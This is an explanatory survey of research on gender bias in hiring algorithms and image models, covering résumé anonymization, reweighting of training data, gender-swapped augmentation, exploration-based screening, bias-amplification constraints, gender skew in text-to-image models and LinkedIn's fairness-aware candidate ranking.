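Parasurama and Sedoc measured how well deleting words hides gender in real résumés. From 709,000 résumés sent to eight US IT firms, they matched 174,000 men with 174,000 women who had similar education, experience and skills. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the chance that a classifier rates a randomly chosen man's résumé as more likely to be a man's than a randomly chosen woman's résumé. A score of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. After they removed names, hobbies and a list of gendered words, a neural language model still scored 0.82. They then deleted the remaining terms that most revealed gender.

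| Further terms deleted | AUROC for gender |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| 1,000 | 0.78 |
| 10,000 | 0.72 |
| 20,000 | 0.64 |
| 40,000 | 0.54 |

The researchers also trained a screening model on the firms' callback decisions. Deleting terms did not hurt its performance until the gender score fell to about 0.7. Further deletions made it worse, and with 40,000 terms gone it was useless. These figures probably overstate how well deletion works, because Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the gender classifier after each round. A retrained classifier could have put more weight on the remaining terms.

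The terms that revealed gender included "scout" and "forklift" for men, and "ballet" and "Wellesley" for women. Among verbs, "founded" and "surpassed" indicated men, while "organized" and "volunteered" indicated women. This makes the account of Amazon's verbs more plausible. Research cited in *The Impact of Gender Information on Hiring Decisions* suggests that the verbs differ partly because women tend to promote themselves less and assess their achievements more conservatively.

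In a separate test, removing gender from the numerical representations of words lowered the score only from 0.68 to 0.67. Parasurama and Sedoc recommend considering constraints that explicitly take gender into account, possibly alongside deletion.

### A neutral word that reveals gender

Applicants increasingly use language models to write their résumés, which can introduce proxies for gender that the applicants did not choose. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) took 30 real, anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company and paired each with 40 names, half male and half female. Several language models wrote a résumé for every pair, or 1,200 per model. Because each profile appeared with every name, differences in qualifications or specialty could not explain any difference between the women's and men's résumés.

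The researchers removed the names and personal details and replaced gendered nouns with shared forms. "Beraterin", a female consultant, became "Berater", and both "Kaufmann" and "Kauffrau" (salesman and saleswoman) became "Kauf-mann/-frau". They then trained a simple classifier on word frequencies and tested it on résumés from other profiles. It identified the gender of the original name for 82.5% of the résumés written by GPT-4o-mini, 87.7% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67.0% of those by the mid-sized version of Qwen 3. Half the names were German and half Turkish, and the same method could hardly tell the two groups of résumés apart, with accuracies between 50% and 52%.

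The most consistent clue for all three models was "Fachkraft", a gender-neutral word for a specialist, which indicated a woman. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to use the gendered alternative and Gemini tended to use "Profi", short for professional. The cleaning rule merged "Fachmann" with "Fachfrau" but did not change "Fachkraft", so the choice between a gendered and a neutral word remained visible. Another rule could merge all three, but somebody has to discover the clue first, and other models may leave other clues. Applicants can reduce the risk by leaving out their names when they ask a chatbot for a résumé.

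The experiment used only 30 profiles and no résumés written by people. It also measured whether gender could be recovered, not whether a screening model would discriminate. A model trained on fair labels would gain little accuracy from using the clue to gender.

### When hiding gender helps

The case for blinding is stronger when people read the résumés. A recruiter may react to a woman's name but is unlikely to have compared thousands of résumés for verbs that suggest an applicant's gender. According to *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review of field trials from IZA World of Labor, employers in most trials invited minority and comparable majority candidates at similar rates once applications were anonymous. In two Swedish trials, women also received more job offers.

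The benefit of blinding depends on what employers would have done otherwise. In a French trial, blinding reduced minority candidates' chances, partly because the firms that volunteered had been inclined to favour them. *Going blind to see more clearly* describes a trial with a similar result in Australia, where over 2,100 public servants shortlisted candidates for a hypothetical senior job. Collins reports in *Recruitment* that they were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women when they could identify the candidates.

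Blinding also affects who applies. Boring, Coffman and colleagues (2026), in *Discrimination, Rejection, and Willingness to Apply*, ran an online experiment in which recruiters hired for a coding task. Recruiters who saw candidates' gender were less likely to hire women than other candidates with the same résumé. Hiding gender made women more willing to apply and did not change men's willingness. Part of this gain disappeared after a rejection, because a blind rejection discouraged women more than one they could attribute to prejudice.

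Deleting names and pronouns is a sensible first step with a trained model, since it narrowed the gender gaps in *Bias in Bios* with almost no loss of accuracy. An auditor still needs to check the result, which requires knowing which applicants are women.

Suppose equal numbers of women and men apply, and the employer selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women. The employer has erased gender from its records, so the auditor guesses it from the text with 68% accuracy, like the neural network in *Bias in Bios*. The applicants whom the auditor labels as men are 68% men and 32% women, so their selection rate is

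0.68 × 40% + 0.32 × 20% = 33.6%

The same calculation gives 26.4% for those labelled as women. The measured gap is about 7 percentage points instead of 20, and the measured four-fifths ratio is 0.79 instead of 0.5, just below the threshold of 0.8.

An auditor who knows the accuracy of the guesses can correct for this. Dividing the apparent gap of 7.2 points by 2 × 0.68 − 1, or 0.36, gives the original 20 points. But the correction assumes that wrong guesses are unrelated to selection. If the model tends to select women whose résumés resemble men's, the auditor will mistake many of the selected women for men, and the corrected figure will overstate the gap.

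An employer can avoid these problems by recording gender separately, hiding it from the recruiters and the model, and giving it to the auditor. Parasurama and Sedoc could measure the effect of deletion only because the firms' records included the gender that applicants had reported. An employer without such records also can't apply an output constraint that depends on gender.

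## Reweighting past hiring records

An employer that keeps gender on file can use it to correct the training data instead of just hiding it from the model. Reweighting counts some records more than others and leaves every résumé and label unchanged. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes the standard version.

### The four weights

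A record with gender g and outcome y gets the weight

W(g, y) = P(g) P(y) / P(g, y)

The top of the fraction is the share of records that would have this combination if gender and hiring were unrelated. The bottom is the share that actually has it.

For example, an employer might have hired 40 of 80 men and 4 of 20 women. Women are 20% of the applicants and the employer hired 44% of all applicants, so if hiring were unrelated to gender, hired women would make up 0.2 × 0.44 = 8.8% of the records. They actually make up 4%, so each hired woman's record gets a weight of 8.8/4, or 2.2.

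| | Records | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hired men | 40 | 0.88 | 35.2 |
| Rejected men | 40 | 1.12 | 44.8 |
| Hired women | 4 | 2.2 | 8.8 |
| Rejected women | 16 | 0.7 | 11.2 |

The weighted records still total 80 men and 20 women, but the hiring rate is now 44% for both. During training, an error on a hired woman's record counts 2.5 times as much as an error on a hired man's.

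If gender is one of the model's inputs, the weights multiply each woman's predicted odds of getting the job by 2.2/0.7, or about 3.1, and each man's by 0.88/1.12, or about 0.79. A woman who would have scored 30% now scores 57%, and a man who would have scored 55% now scores 49%. *Reweighting is not Harmless* (Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent formula for logistic regression and notes that the smaller group always moves further. Both groups move towards the overall hiring rate, which is already close to the larger group's rate.

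For algorithms that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders propose resampling, which builds a new training file to match the weighted totals: about 35 hired men, 45 rejected men, 9 hired women and 11 rejected women. Since there are only four hired women, some of their records must appear several times. The simple version picks records at random. Preferential sampling instead duplicates and removes the records closest to the border between acceptance and rejection, because prejudice is most likely to have determined the outcome in close cases.

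Kamiran and Calders also describe a more intrusive method that changes labels. In this example, it would relabel the five most promising rejected women as "hired" and the five weakest hired men as "rejected", bringing the hiring rates to 45% and 44%.

### Accuracy and the remaining gap

Kamiran and Calders tested these methods on US census records of 48,842 people by predicting who earned over $50,000 a year. The share of high earners was 19.5 percentage points higher among men than among women. A decision tree trained on the unaltered records predicted high earnings more often for men, by 16.5 points. Deleting the sex column did not help, as the gap was then 16.7 points. Some people's sex could still be inferred from another column, which contained the values "husband" and "wife".

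Preferential sampling reduced the gap to 3.3 points and lowered accuracy from 86.1% to 84.3%. Predicting low earnings for everyone would have been about 76% accurate. Plain reweighting also kept accuracy high, but relabelling and preferential sampling gave a better trade-off between accuracy and equality.

Closing the gap unavoidably lowers measured accuracy, which here means agreement with the employer's past decisions. Kamiran and Calders prove that if a model reproduces the labels perfectly and the number of hires has to stay the same, each point removed from the gap lowers accuracy by at least 2 × (share of women) × (share of men) points. For the employer above this is 0.32, so closing the 30-point gap lowers accuracy by at least 9.6 points.

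Reweighting removes the gap from the training data but usually not from the model's predictions. For example, the committee with the perfect work test hired 32 of 40 suitable men and 4 of 10 suitable women. After reweighting, the model gives men who passed the test a score of 0.77 and women who passed a score of 0.60. With a cut-off of 0.5, it now selects every suitable applicant, which is a clear improvement. But if the employer has only 40 places, men still get all of them because they score higher.

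The difference remains because the formula ignores the test. It equalises the overall hiring rates of men and women, not the rates of men and women with the same result. An employer could calculate the weights separately for the applicants who passed, which would give each of them a score of 0.72. Someone would then have to decide which qualifications justify a difference in hiring rates, and each weight would be based on fewer records. Kamiran and Calders mention a similar refinement as future work.

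*Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness* (Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi, 2025) compares four ways of changing training data. In the original census data, women were 0.36 times as likely as men to have the label "high earner". Reweighting brought this ratio to exactly 1, as the formula guarantees. A method that makes small random changes to features and labels brought it to 0.82. Another, which re-encodes each person's data to hide their gender, brought it to only 0.60 and also cut the share of people labelled high earners from 24% to 10%. The fourth method changes only features, not labels, so the ratio stayed at 0.36.

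These figures describe the data. For trained models, Oldfield and colleagues show results only for logistic regression on the census file, where reweighting reduced the gap between women and men with little loss of accuracy. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) covers artificial records generated to protect people's privacy. It reports that reweighting gave the most stable improvement of three data-level methods, with some loss of accuracy.

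In *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation*, Saini, Hernandez and colleagues (2025) found that, across eleven datasets, Kamiran and Calders' weights gave no significantly better combination of equality and predictive performance than weighting every record equally. Weights found by automated trial and error did better, but each search required evaluating 1,000 sets of weights.

### When few or no women were hired

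The fewer women an employer has hired, the more weight each hired woman's record receives. The table keeps the number of men hired at 40 out of 80 and varies how many of the 20 women who applied were hired.

| Women hired | Weight of each |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 8.2 |
| 0 | undefined |

If the employer hired one woman and she plays the violin, her weighted record has the same effect on the algorithm as records of eight successful women who all play the violin. If the employer had hired a rower instead, the model might have been quite different. Statisticians use the term "variance" for this sensitivity to the particular sample. It is noticeable even with four hired women. By a standard formula, the 20 weighted women's records then carry about as much information as 15 equally weighted ones.

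If no women were hired, P(woman, hired) is zero, so the formula divides by zero, and there are no records of hired women to weight. The formula still gives the 20 rejected women a weight of 0.6 each, so the weighted data contains the equivalent of 12 rejected women and no hired ones. The all-male record of presidents has the same problem. Resampling also fails because there are no records of successful women to duplicate.

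Relabelling can still be carried out, and would mark eight of the rejected women as hired. But it would choose them using a model trained on records in which only men were hired.

### The assumption of equal suitability

Reweighting aims at equal hiring rates, which makes sense only if the gap in past hiring reflects no difference in suitability. Suppose the job required a licence that half of the men but only a fifth of the women had, and the committee chose correctly. The weights would be the same as if prejudice had produced that gap. If the records don't show who had a licence, reweighting raises the scores of many women who can't do the job.

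Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect of reweighting when the labels are accurate. They simulated 3,000 datasets for each of several conditions, with medical uses in mind. In the condition most like the hiring example, the smaller group was a fifth of the population and had a lower base rate (7% versus 10%). Reweighting reduced the share of true cases the model missed by 11.2 percentage points in the smaller group but raised it by 2.0 points in the larger group. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points, so an employer that monitored only accuracy would not notice that the model missed more suitable men.

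The formula can also work against women. When the smaller group had the higher base rate, its share of missed cases rose from 30.7% to 36.8%. Reweighting would therefore lower women's scores at an employer that gets few women applicants but hires them at a higher rate than men.

If the labels are biased, a drop in measured accuracy may be a good sign. *ABCFair* (2024) compared fairness methods on a school-performance dataset with both biased and unbiased labels, training all the models on the biased ones. The fairer models' predictions matched the biased test labels less closely but the unbiased ones more closely. Few employers have a second set of labels, so they have to use other evidence, such as a work test, to judge whether their labels are biased.

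### Gender-swapped copies

Engineers can also create the missing records. In counterfactual data augmentation, they copy every record, reverse the gender in the copy and keep the label. The employer's 100 records become 200, with 44 of the 100 men and 44 of the 100 women labelled "hired". This works even if the employer never hired a woman, because copying the records of the 40 hired men creates records of 40 hired women.

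In a file with a gender column, swapping has much the same effect as deleting the column. Swapping is more useful for text, where engineers can exchange names, pronouns and phrases such as "women's chess club" without leaving sentences incomplete.

Copying the label means assuming that the same record deserves the same decision whatever the applicant's gender. This is reasonable, but the original decision may have been wrong. If a prejudiced committee rejected a suitable woman, her copy is a suitable man labelled "rejected". The model then learns to treat men and women with her record equally badly.

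The method also depends on the engineers finding every proxy. Suppose all 20 women attended women's colleges and the engineers don't change the college column. In the enlarged file, 8 of the 40 graduates of women's colleges were hired (20%), compared with 80 of the 160 other people (50%), which is the same gap as in the original file. Reweighting would have brought both rates to 44%, because a weight applies to the whole record, including proxies that nobody has noticed.

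Changing more of the record is also difficult, because some details have no obvious counterpart for the other gender. An engineer would have to decide what the male equivalent of maternity leave is, and whether an employer would have viewed it the same way. Even a carefully altered copy of a successful man's record is not evidence of how a real woman did in the job.

### Interviewing candidates the model is unsure of

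To get that evidence, an employer has to interview some of the overlooked applicants. In *Hiring as Exploration*, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025) designed a screening algorithm to do this. They used 88,666 applications from 2016 to 2019 for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company. The company's recruiters rejected about 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire.

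Li and colleagues compared two algorithms. The first, an ordinary supervised model, estimated each applicant's chance of getting and accepting the job if interviewed, and picked the highest estimates. The second added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = estimated chance + 1.96 × uncertainty

Suppose one candidate resembles hundreds of earlier ones and has an estimated chance of 12%, with an uncertainty of 1 point. Another has an unusual background, an estimate of 10% and an uncertainty of 5 points. Their scores are about 14 and 20, so the second candidate gets the interview. The bonus for uncertainty is larger the more a candidate differs from the average, especially in features that seldom vary in the training data.

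Both algorithms learned from the company's 2016–2017 records and then selected from later applicants, retraining on the new outcomes after every 100 applicants. The bonus for a type of candidate shrinks as evidence about that type accumulates. If those candidates do badly, the algorithm stops choosing them, so it doesn't guarantee any group a share of the interviews.

| Interviewees chosen by | Hired, out of those interviewed | Women | Black or Hispanic |
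|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 34% | 9.4% |
| Ordinary model | 32% | 41% | 4.2% |
| Model with uncertainty bonus | 27% | 38% | 24.3% |

The hiring rates for the two algorithms are estimates, because the company never interviewed many of the people the algorithms chose. Li and colleagues inferred these people's chances from interviewed applicants with similar records. This would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data didn't show. But the company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and strict recruiters' choices were no better than those of lenient ones, so recruiters probably hadn't noticed such weaknesses.

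The uncertainty bonus greatly increased the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees, but not the share of women. Both algorithms chose more women than the recruiters did, and the ordinary model chose the most. A likely reason is that women already made up about a third of both applicants and hires, so the company's records contained plenty of evidence about them, while Black and Hispanic applicants were 13% of the pool and under 5% of hires. A company that has hired hardly any women would have less evidence about them, so the bonus might help women more there, though this study is not enough to confirm it.

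Li and colleagues also gave the ordinary model a quota, so that the ethnic mix of its interviewees matched that of the applicants. Its estimated hiring rate fell to about 10%, no better than the recruiters'. They attribute the drop to applying the quota to each batch of 100 applicants, whether or not that batch contained strong candidates from each group.

The study replayed old records, so the algorithms could learn only from candidates the company had interviewed. An employer that had never interviewed women would have to try the method on live applications, and would probably have to accept a few more unsuccessful interviews at first. In this study, the model with the bonus produced about five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the ordinary model.

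More interviews also don't help if the interviewers are prejudiced, because the new labels will be biased too. Later job performance might be a better label, but Li and colleagues had performance ratings or promotion records for only about 200 of the people hired.

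## Exaggerated gender patterns in images and a constraint that limits them

An output constraint does not change the training data, unlike reweighting or adding gender-swapped copies. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) designed one in *Men Also Like Shopping* for models that label photographs, because they had found bias amplification, meaning that the gender ratios in the models' labels were more lopsided than those in the training data.

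### The cooking example

Zhao and colleagues used two collections of web photographs. Each picture in the first, imSitu, is labeled with an activity, such as cooking, and with the people and things involved, such as a woman and the spatula she uses. The researchers kept 212 activities that people do, with about 60,000 pictures. The second, MS-COCO, lists the objects in each picture but not people's gender, so the researchers took gender from the captions. They kept 66 kinds of object that often appear with people.

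Their measure of bias for an activity is the share of men:

share of men = men / (men + women)

They calculated it from the training labels and again from the labels the model gave to new pictures. Mean amplification is the average, over all activities, of

majority gender's share in the predictions − its share in the training data

Men were 33% of the people cooking in the training data but 16% in the predictions. For "serving", their share fell from 40% to 12%, and for "tuning" it rose from 88% to 100%. Fewer than half of the activities became more skewed, but the changes were large enough to make the mean amplification 5.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for objects. Knives, forks and spoons became more strongly associated with women, and keyboards and computer mice with men.

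### Why the likeliest label exaggerates a majority

Context helps a model label unclear objects in pictures. If somebody is cooking, the blurred object in their hand may well be a spatula. But the model also uses context to label the gender of a blurred cook, and because most cooks in its training data were women, it is likely to label the cook as a woman.

Suppose 200 new pictures show 134 women and 66 men cooking, the same ratio as in training. In half of them the person is clearly visible, and the model correctly labels 67 women and 33 men. The other half show only a back or a pair of hands, so the model can use only the activity to predict gender. It correctly estimates a 67% chance that each of these people is a woman. Since it must give one label, it picks the likelier one and labels all 100 people as women. The total is 167 women and 33 men, so the men's share falls from 33% to 16.5%,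 very close to the real result.

The model's estimates in this example are perfectly calibrated. The exaggeration comes from converting a 67% probability into a yes or a no, just as a cut-off of 0.5 turned the hiring committee's preference for men into the exclusion of all women. Always answering "woman" is the most accurate policy, because it is right for 67 of the 100 unclear pictures. Answering "woman" at random 67% of the time would preserve the ratio but be right for only about 56.

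Most unclear pictures contain some weak clue, such as short hair. Suppose the clue multiplies the odds of a man by 1.5. For cooking, the odds start at two to one in favour of a woman and fall to 1.33 to one, so the model still labels the person a woman. For an activity with equal numbers of men and women, the model's label follows the clue, and it mistakes men for women about as often as women for men, so the errors roughly cancel out. This may be why Zhao and colleagues found more amplification, 7.2 points on average, in activities where one gender's share was above 70%.

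### A constraint on all the labels together

Normally the model gives each picture the labels with the highest score, where the score is the logarithm of a probability. Zhao and colleagues instead choose the labels for all pictures together, in order to

maximise the total score of all the labels

while keeping, for every activity,

b − 0.05 ≤ share of men in the predictions ≤ b + 0.05

Here b is the share of men in the training data. For cooking, the limits are 28% and 38%.

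Solving this directly is difficult, because whether one label is allowed depends on thousands of others. Lagrange multipliers make it manageable by replacing each limit with a price for breaking it. Let W and M be the numbers of women and men that the model labels as cooking. The lower limit, M/(M + W) ≥ 0.28, is the same as

0.28W − 0.72M ≤ 0

When the left side is positive, it equals the number of pictures that would have to change from "woman" to "man". With 167 women and 33 men, it is 23. Changing 23 pictures would give 56 men out of 200, or exactly 28%.

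The method subtracts λ times this shortfall from the total score, where λ is the multiplier. Each "woman cooking" label now costs 0.28λ and each "man cooking" label earns 0.72λ, so "man" gains λ on "woman" in every cooking picture. Because the adjustment is a fixed amount per label, the original algorithm can again handle each picture separately. The procedure has four steps:

1. Set every λ to zero and label the pictures as usual.
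2. Calculate the shortfall for each limit.
3. Raise each λ by a small step times its shortfall. If there is a surplus, lower λ, but never below zero.
4. Label all the pictures again with the adjusted scores and return to step 2.

With a step of 0.01, an invented run for cooking might begin like this:

| Round | λ | Men | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 33 | 23 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 41 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 47 | 9 |
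| 4 | 0.47 | 50 | 6 |

In round 2, the label changes wherever "woman" was ahead by less than 0.23, meaning the model's estimated probability of a woman was at most 56%. The method therefore changes the least certain labels first, which reduces accuracy only slightly. This run works only if the unclear pictures have different scores. If all 100 had the same score, they would all switch at once, and no value of λ would bring the share within the limits.

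If the procedure satisfies every limit, the result is the best possible set of labels. Zhao and colleagues stopped after 100 rounds with many limits still broken. These are their results on test pictures:

| | Activities | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Mean amplification, before | 4.2 points | 4.0 points |
| Mean amplification, after | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| Ratios outside the limits, before | 149 | 38 |
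| Ratios outside the limits, after | 102 | 16 |
| Recognition score, before | 24.14% | 45.40% |
| Recognition score, after | 24.01% | 45.38% |

The constraint removed 40% of the amplification for activities and 47% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. The loss is small partly because the recognition score covers much more than gender. Cooking improved less than average. The men's share rose from 16% to 20%, still well below the lower limit of 28%.

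The method needs a large batch of pictures, because a single picture has no gender ratio. It also assumes that new pictures have the same ratio as the training data. If the new pictures came from restaurants where most of the cooks were men, the constraint could push the model towards wrong labels.

Even if the constraint worked perfectly, it would stop a model from adding to the historical skew in its training data but would preserve the skew itself. Men would make up about a third of the cooks, as they did in the training data. For the all-male file of presidents, b is 100%, so the constraint would allow at most 5% women.

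An engineer could set b to one half instead. This makes little sense for photographs of real people, because the model would have to mislabel some of them to reach the target. The choice of target is much more open for pictures of people who don't exist, because there is no real person to mislabel.

### Generated pictures of occupations

A text-to-image model makes a picture from a written description, or prompt. It starts from random noise, so it doesn't have to produce the most common kind of person every time. But many models have a setting called guidance, which pushes each picture to match the prompt more closely and reduces variety. This can exaggerate a majority in much the same way as choosing the most likely label.

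Measuring bias amplification in the strict sense requires counting the people in the training images. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) did this for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an early model in a widely used free family, using four wordings of the prompt.

| Occupation | Women in training images | Women in generated images, by wording |
|---|---|---|
| CEO | 15% | 1% to 19% |
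| Engineer | 21% | 0% to 11% |
| Cook | 35% | 16% to 75% |
| Author | 43% | 57% to 88% |

Every prompt wording amplified the skew for engineers. For cooks, some wordings exaggerated the male majority and others reversed it, so a test with a single prompt can be misleading.

Most recent studies compare generated images with the workforce rather than with the training images. The two comparisons can disagree, because photographs on the web may already underrepresent women. In the workforce figures in *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), women make up 31% of US chief executives, about twice their share of the training images for "CEO". A constraint like Zhao and colleagues' would therefore set a target of about half the real share.

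Gupta and Brown generated 8,000 images of 20 occupations with four generations of Stable Diffusion. Women hold about half the jobs in these occupations on average, but 76.4% of the images showed men. The share showing men rose from 77% in version 1.5 to 81% in the later SDXL, then fell to 70% in version 3 Medium. Software labeled the genders, and its labels matched a human check on 48 of 50 images.

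Exaggeration of historical patterns can't explain all of these results. Among the ten occupations that Gupta and Brown class as historically female, 57.6% of the images showed men. Women are 92% of US hair stylists but were only 31% of the hair stylists in SDXL's images. These models seem to have a general tendency to show men, which adds to the skew toward men in historically male occupations and counteracts the skew toward women in historically female ones.

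*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) found a similar asymmetry across 365 occupations. This table, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the share of occupations in which each model exaggerated the real gender majority.

| Model | Occupations with mostly men | Occupations with mostly women |
|---|---|---|
| Flux | 86% | 61% |
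| Flux-Schnell | 88% | 63% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 85% | 53% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 79% | 42% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 82% | 41% |

All five models usually exaggerated male majorities. For example, 43.9% of financial analysts in the United States are women, compared with 16% in the images, according to one of the co-authors (Smith, 2025, *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It’s Science*). The models differed on female majorities, and larger models were not noticeably less biased.

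Commercial generators vary too. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney showed a woman for only 11 of 67 occupations when the prompt gave just the occupation's name. *Gender Disparities in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Images of Hospital Leadership* compared three generators on four senior hospital jobs. Men hold 60.1% of these jobs in the US, but they made up 86.5% of the people shown by OpenAI's DALL-E, 69.5% by Midjourney and 50.3% by Google's Imagen. Imagen was balanced overall but not accurate for each job, since it showed 38% of chief nursing officers as men when the real figure is 9.4%. Google has also instructed its Gemini model to diversify the people it depicts.

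Some generated images roughly match the real gender balance of a job. In *Demographic Disparities in AI-Generated Versus Search-Engine-Sourced Images of Ophthalmologists*, 69% of the generated eye doctors were men, compared with 73% of those in the US workforce. But *Seeing Is Believing?* found that 82% of generated specialty doctors were men, compared with 47% of those in England's health service. Most of these measurements show that AI images are biased against women, but the size of the skew, and sometimes its direction, depends on the model, the job and the prompt.

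### What people conclude from the pictures

In *Propagation of societal gender inequality by internet search algorithms*, Vlasceanu and Amodio (2022) tested whether skewed pictures influence hiring. They first searched Google Images for "person" in the main language of 37 countries, and repeated the search three months later for 52 countries. The share of men among the first 100 results correlated with a country's gender inequality, at 0.47 in the first round and 0.50 in the second. It was about 90% in Hungary and Turkey, 50% in Iceland and Finland, and 30% in Belgium. For the 30 countries in both rounds, the two shares correlated at only 0.60, so a single search gives a rough measure.

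The researchers then showed 130 Americans made-up pages of image results for four obscure occupations, such as peruker (a wig-maker). On some pages 90% of the people were men, and on others half were. Participants said a woman was the more typical worker 58% of the time after the balanced pages, compared with 31% after the mostly male pages. When they had to choose between a man and a woman for a job, with a photograph of each, they chose the woman about 25 percentage points more often after a balanced page (95% interval 16 to 33 points).

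In this experiment, nearly all the change in participants' views came from the balanced pages. The mostly male pages had little effect because participants had already assumed that such workers were men. In a follow-up with 137 people, pages with 90% men and pages with 70% women each shifted opinion in the expected direction. Another study, of 128 people, again found an effect on hiring choices.

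These effects are large, but the experiment was designed to make them easy to detect. Participants knew almost nothing about the occupations, made their decisions right after seeing the pages and had no résumés to consider. The effects are smaller with familiar occupations. *Representativeness and face-ism* cites a 2015 study by Kay, in which image results shifted people's estimates of gender shares by about 7%.

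*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* describes an experiment with pictures of financial managers generated by Stable Diffusion, 85% of which showed White men. One hundred people repeatedly picked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager, before and after seeing these pictures in sets of three for 1.5 seconds. They picked White men 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% afterward, while their choices of women of any race fell from 46% to 42%. A control group that saw abstract patterns picked White men slightly less often afterward. The researchers did not test how long the effect lasts.

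### Age, gender and ChatGPT's résumés

A set of images with equal numbers of women and men can still contain other stereotypes. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) reports that women consistently appeared younger than men across nearly 1.4 million images and videos. The gap was 6.5 years for celebrities on the film site IMDb. US census data show no systematic age difference between women and men in the workforce.

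In their experiment, 459 Americans each searched Google for 22 occupations or, in the control group, for unrelated things such as apples. Those who searched for occupations uploaded one picture for each occupation and then estimated the average age of people in that job. Participants who had uploaded a picture of a woman gave estimates 5.46 years lower than those who had uploaded a picture of a man for the same occupation.

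This figure probably overstates the effect of the pictures, because participants chose which picture to upload. Someone who thinks of an occupation's workers as young may also be more likely to pick a young woman. The control group already had an age gap of 2.15 years between occupations they thought of as female and those they thought of as male. The gap in the image group was 0.84 years larger, which is a better estimate of what the search added. The control group also preferred younger recruits for the occupations they associated with women, but this correlation doesn't show that pictures caused the preference.

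Guilbeault and colleagues also had GPT-4o mini, a small ChatGPT model, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations under men's and women's names. The women in these résumés were on average 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 years less experience. When the model scored the résumés from 1 to 100, older applicants did better. Young women scored higher than young men, but each additional year was worth 0.04 points more to a man than to a woman. That adds up to one point over 25 years, which would matter mainly when an employer ranks many applicants with nearly equal scores.

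The model scored résumés it had written itself, and the men's and women's résumés differed in content. The experiment therefore shows that stereotypes can enter a résumé as the model writes it. It can't show how the model would score the same real résumé under two names, which requires a paired-résumé test.

### How far the evidence supports a loop

Vlasceanu and Amodio propose a cycle in which an unequal society produces skewed outputs, which lead people to make decisions that keep society unequal. The evidence for the first link is a correlation across countries, which may have other causes, such as differences in what local websites publish. The evidence that outputs change judgements is much stronger because it comes from randomised experiments, but these measured hypothetical choices within minutes of exposure. None of the studies tested whether the pictures changed whom real employers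 hired, or whether those hires changed the data for a later model.

Generated pictures can also enter training data directly, without first influencing people, because developers increasingly train models on synthetic images, as Girrbach and colleagues note. Suppose a generator halves the share of men among cooks, roughly as the labelling model did. If each new version learned only from the previous version's pictures, the men's share would fall from 33% to 16.5%, then to about 8% and 4%. If generated pictures made up a tenth of each new training set and the rest were photographs in which 33% of cooks were men, the men's share in the training data would settle at about 31%.

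## Rules for candidate rankings and job adverts at LinkedIn and Meta

Zhao and colleagues' constraint balances labels across a large batch of pictures. Overall balance would not be enough for a ranked list of job candidates. A recruiter reads from the top and may stop anywhere, so a list with the right number of women could still have all of them at the bottom. In *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe a rule that applies at every stopping point. They developed it at LinkedIn for Recruiter, a tool that employers use to search for candidates.

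### LinkedIn's ranking rule

A machine learning model first scores everyone who matches the recruiter's search by how likely a successful hire is. Let p be women's share of these matches. For every k, the first k candidates must satisfy

p × k, rounded down ≤ number of women ≤ p × k, rounded up

and the same goes for men with their own share. If 40% of the matches are women, the top three must include at least one woman (0.4 × 3 = 1.2), the top five must include two and the top ten four.

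The algorithm fills the list one place at a time. If a gender is about to fall below its minimum, the place goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate of that gender. Otherwise, it goes to the highest-scoring remaining candidate of any gender that has not reached its maximum. The table shows how this works for twelve invented candidates from a search in which 40% of all matches are women.

| Position | Model's order | After re-ranking |
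|---|---|---|
| 1 | man, 95 | man, 95 |
| 2 | man, 93 | man, 93 |
| 3 | man, 91 | woman, 88 |
| 4 | man, 90 | man, 91 |
| 5 | woman, 88 | woman, 81 |
| 6 | man, 87 | man, 90 |
| 7 | man, 85 | man, 87 |
| 8 | man, 84 | woman, 79 |
| 9 | man, 82 | man, 85 |
| 10 | woman, 81 | woman, 77 |
| 11 | woman, 79 | man, 84 |
| 12 | woman, 77 | man, 82 |

The minimum for women determines who takes places 3, 5, 8 and 10. Two women with scores of 79 and 77 replace two men with 84 and 82 in the top ten, which lowers its total score from 876 to 866, or by 1.1%. The loss is small because the scores are close together. If these two women had scored 50 each, the loss would have been 7.5%.

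Even the 1.1% may not be a real loss if the scores are biased. If prejudice in past hiring has lowered every woman's score by five points, the two women who enter the top ten are exactly as strong as the two men who leave it.

Rounding down makes the rule weak when few of the matching candidates are women. If women are 15% of the matches, the first six candidates can all be men, and if women are 2%, the first 49 can be.

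Geyik and colleagues chose an output constraint mainly for practical reasons. One reason was that it works with any scoring model. They also prove that the algorithm always meets the minimums for up to three groups. With four or more groups, such as combinations of gender and age, it can fail to meet them.

### The live test

For three weeks in 2018, LinkedIn showed re-ranked lists to a random half of several hundred thousand Recruiter users and the model's original lists to the rest. The original lists met the minimum at every position in 33% of searches, compared with 95% for the re-ranked lists.

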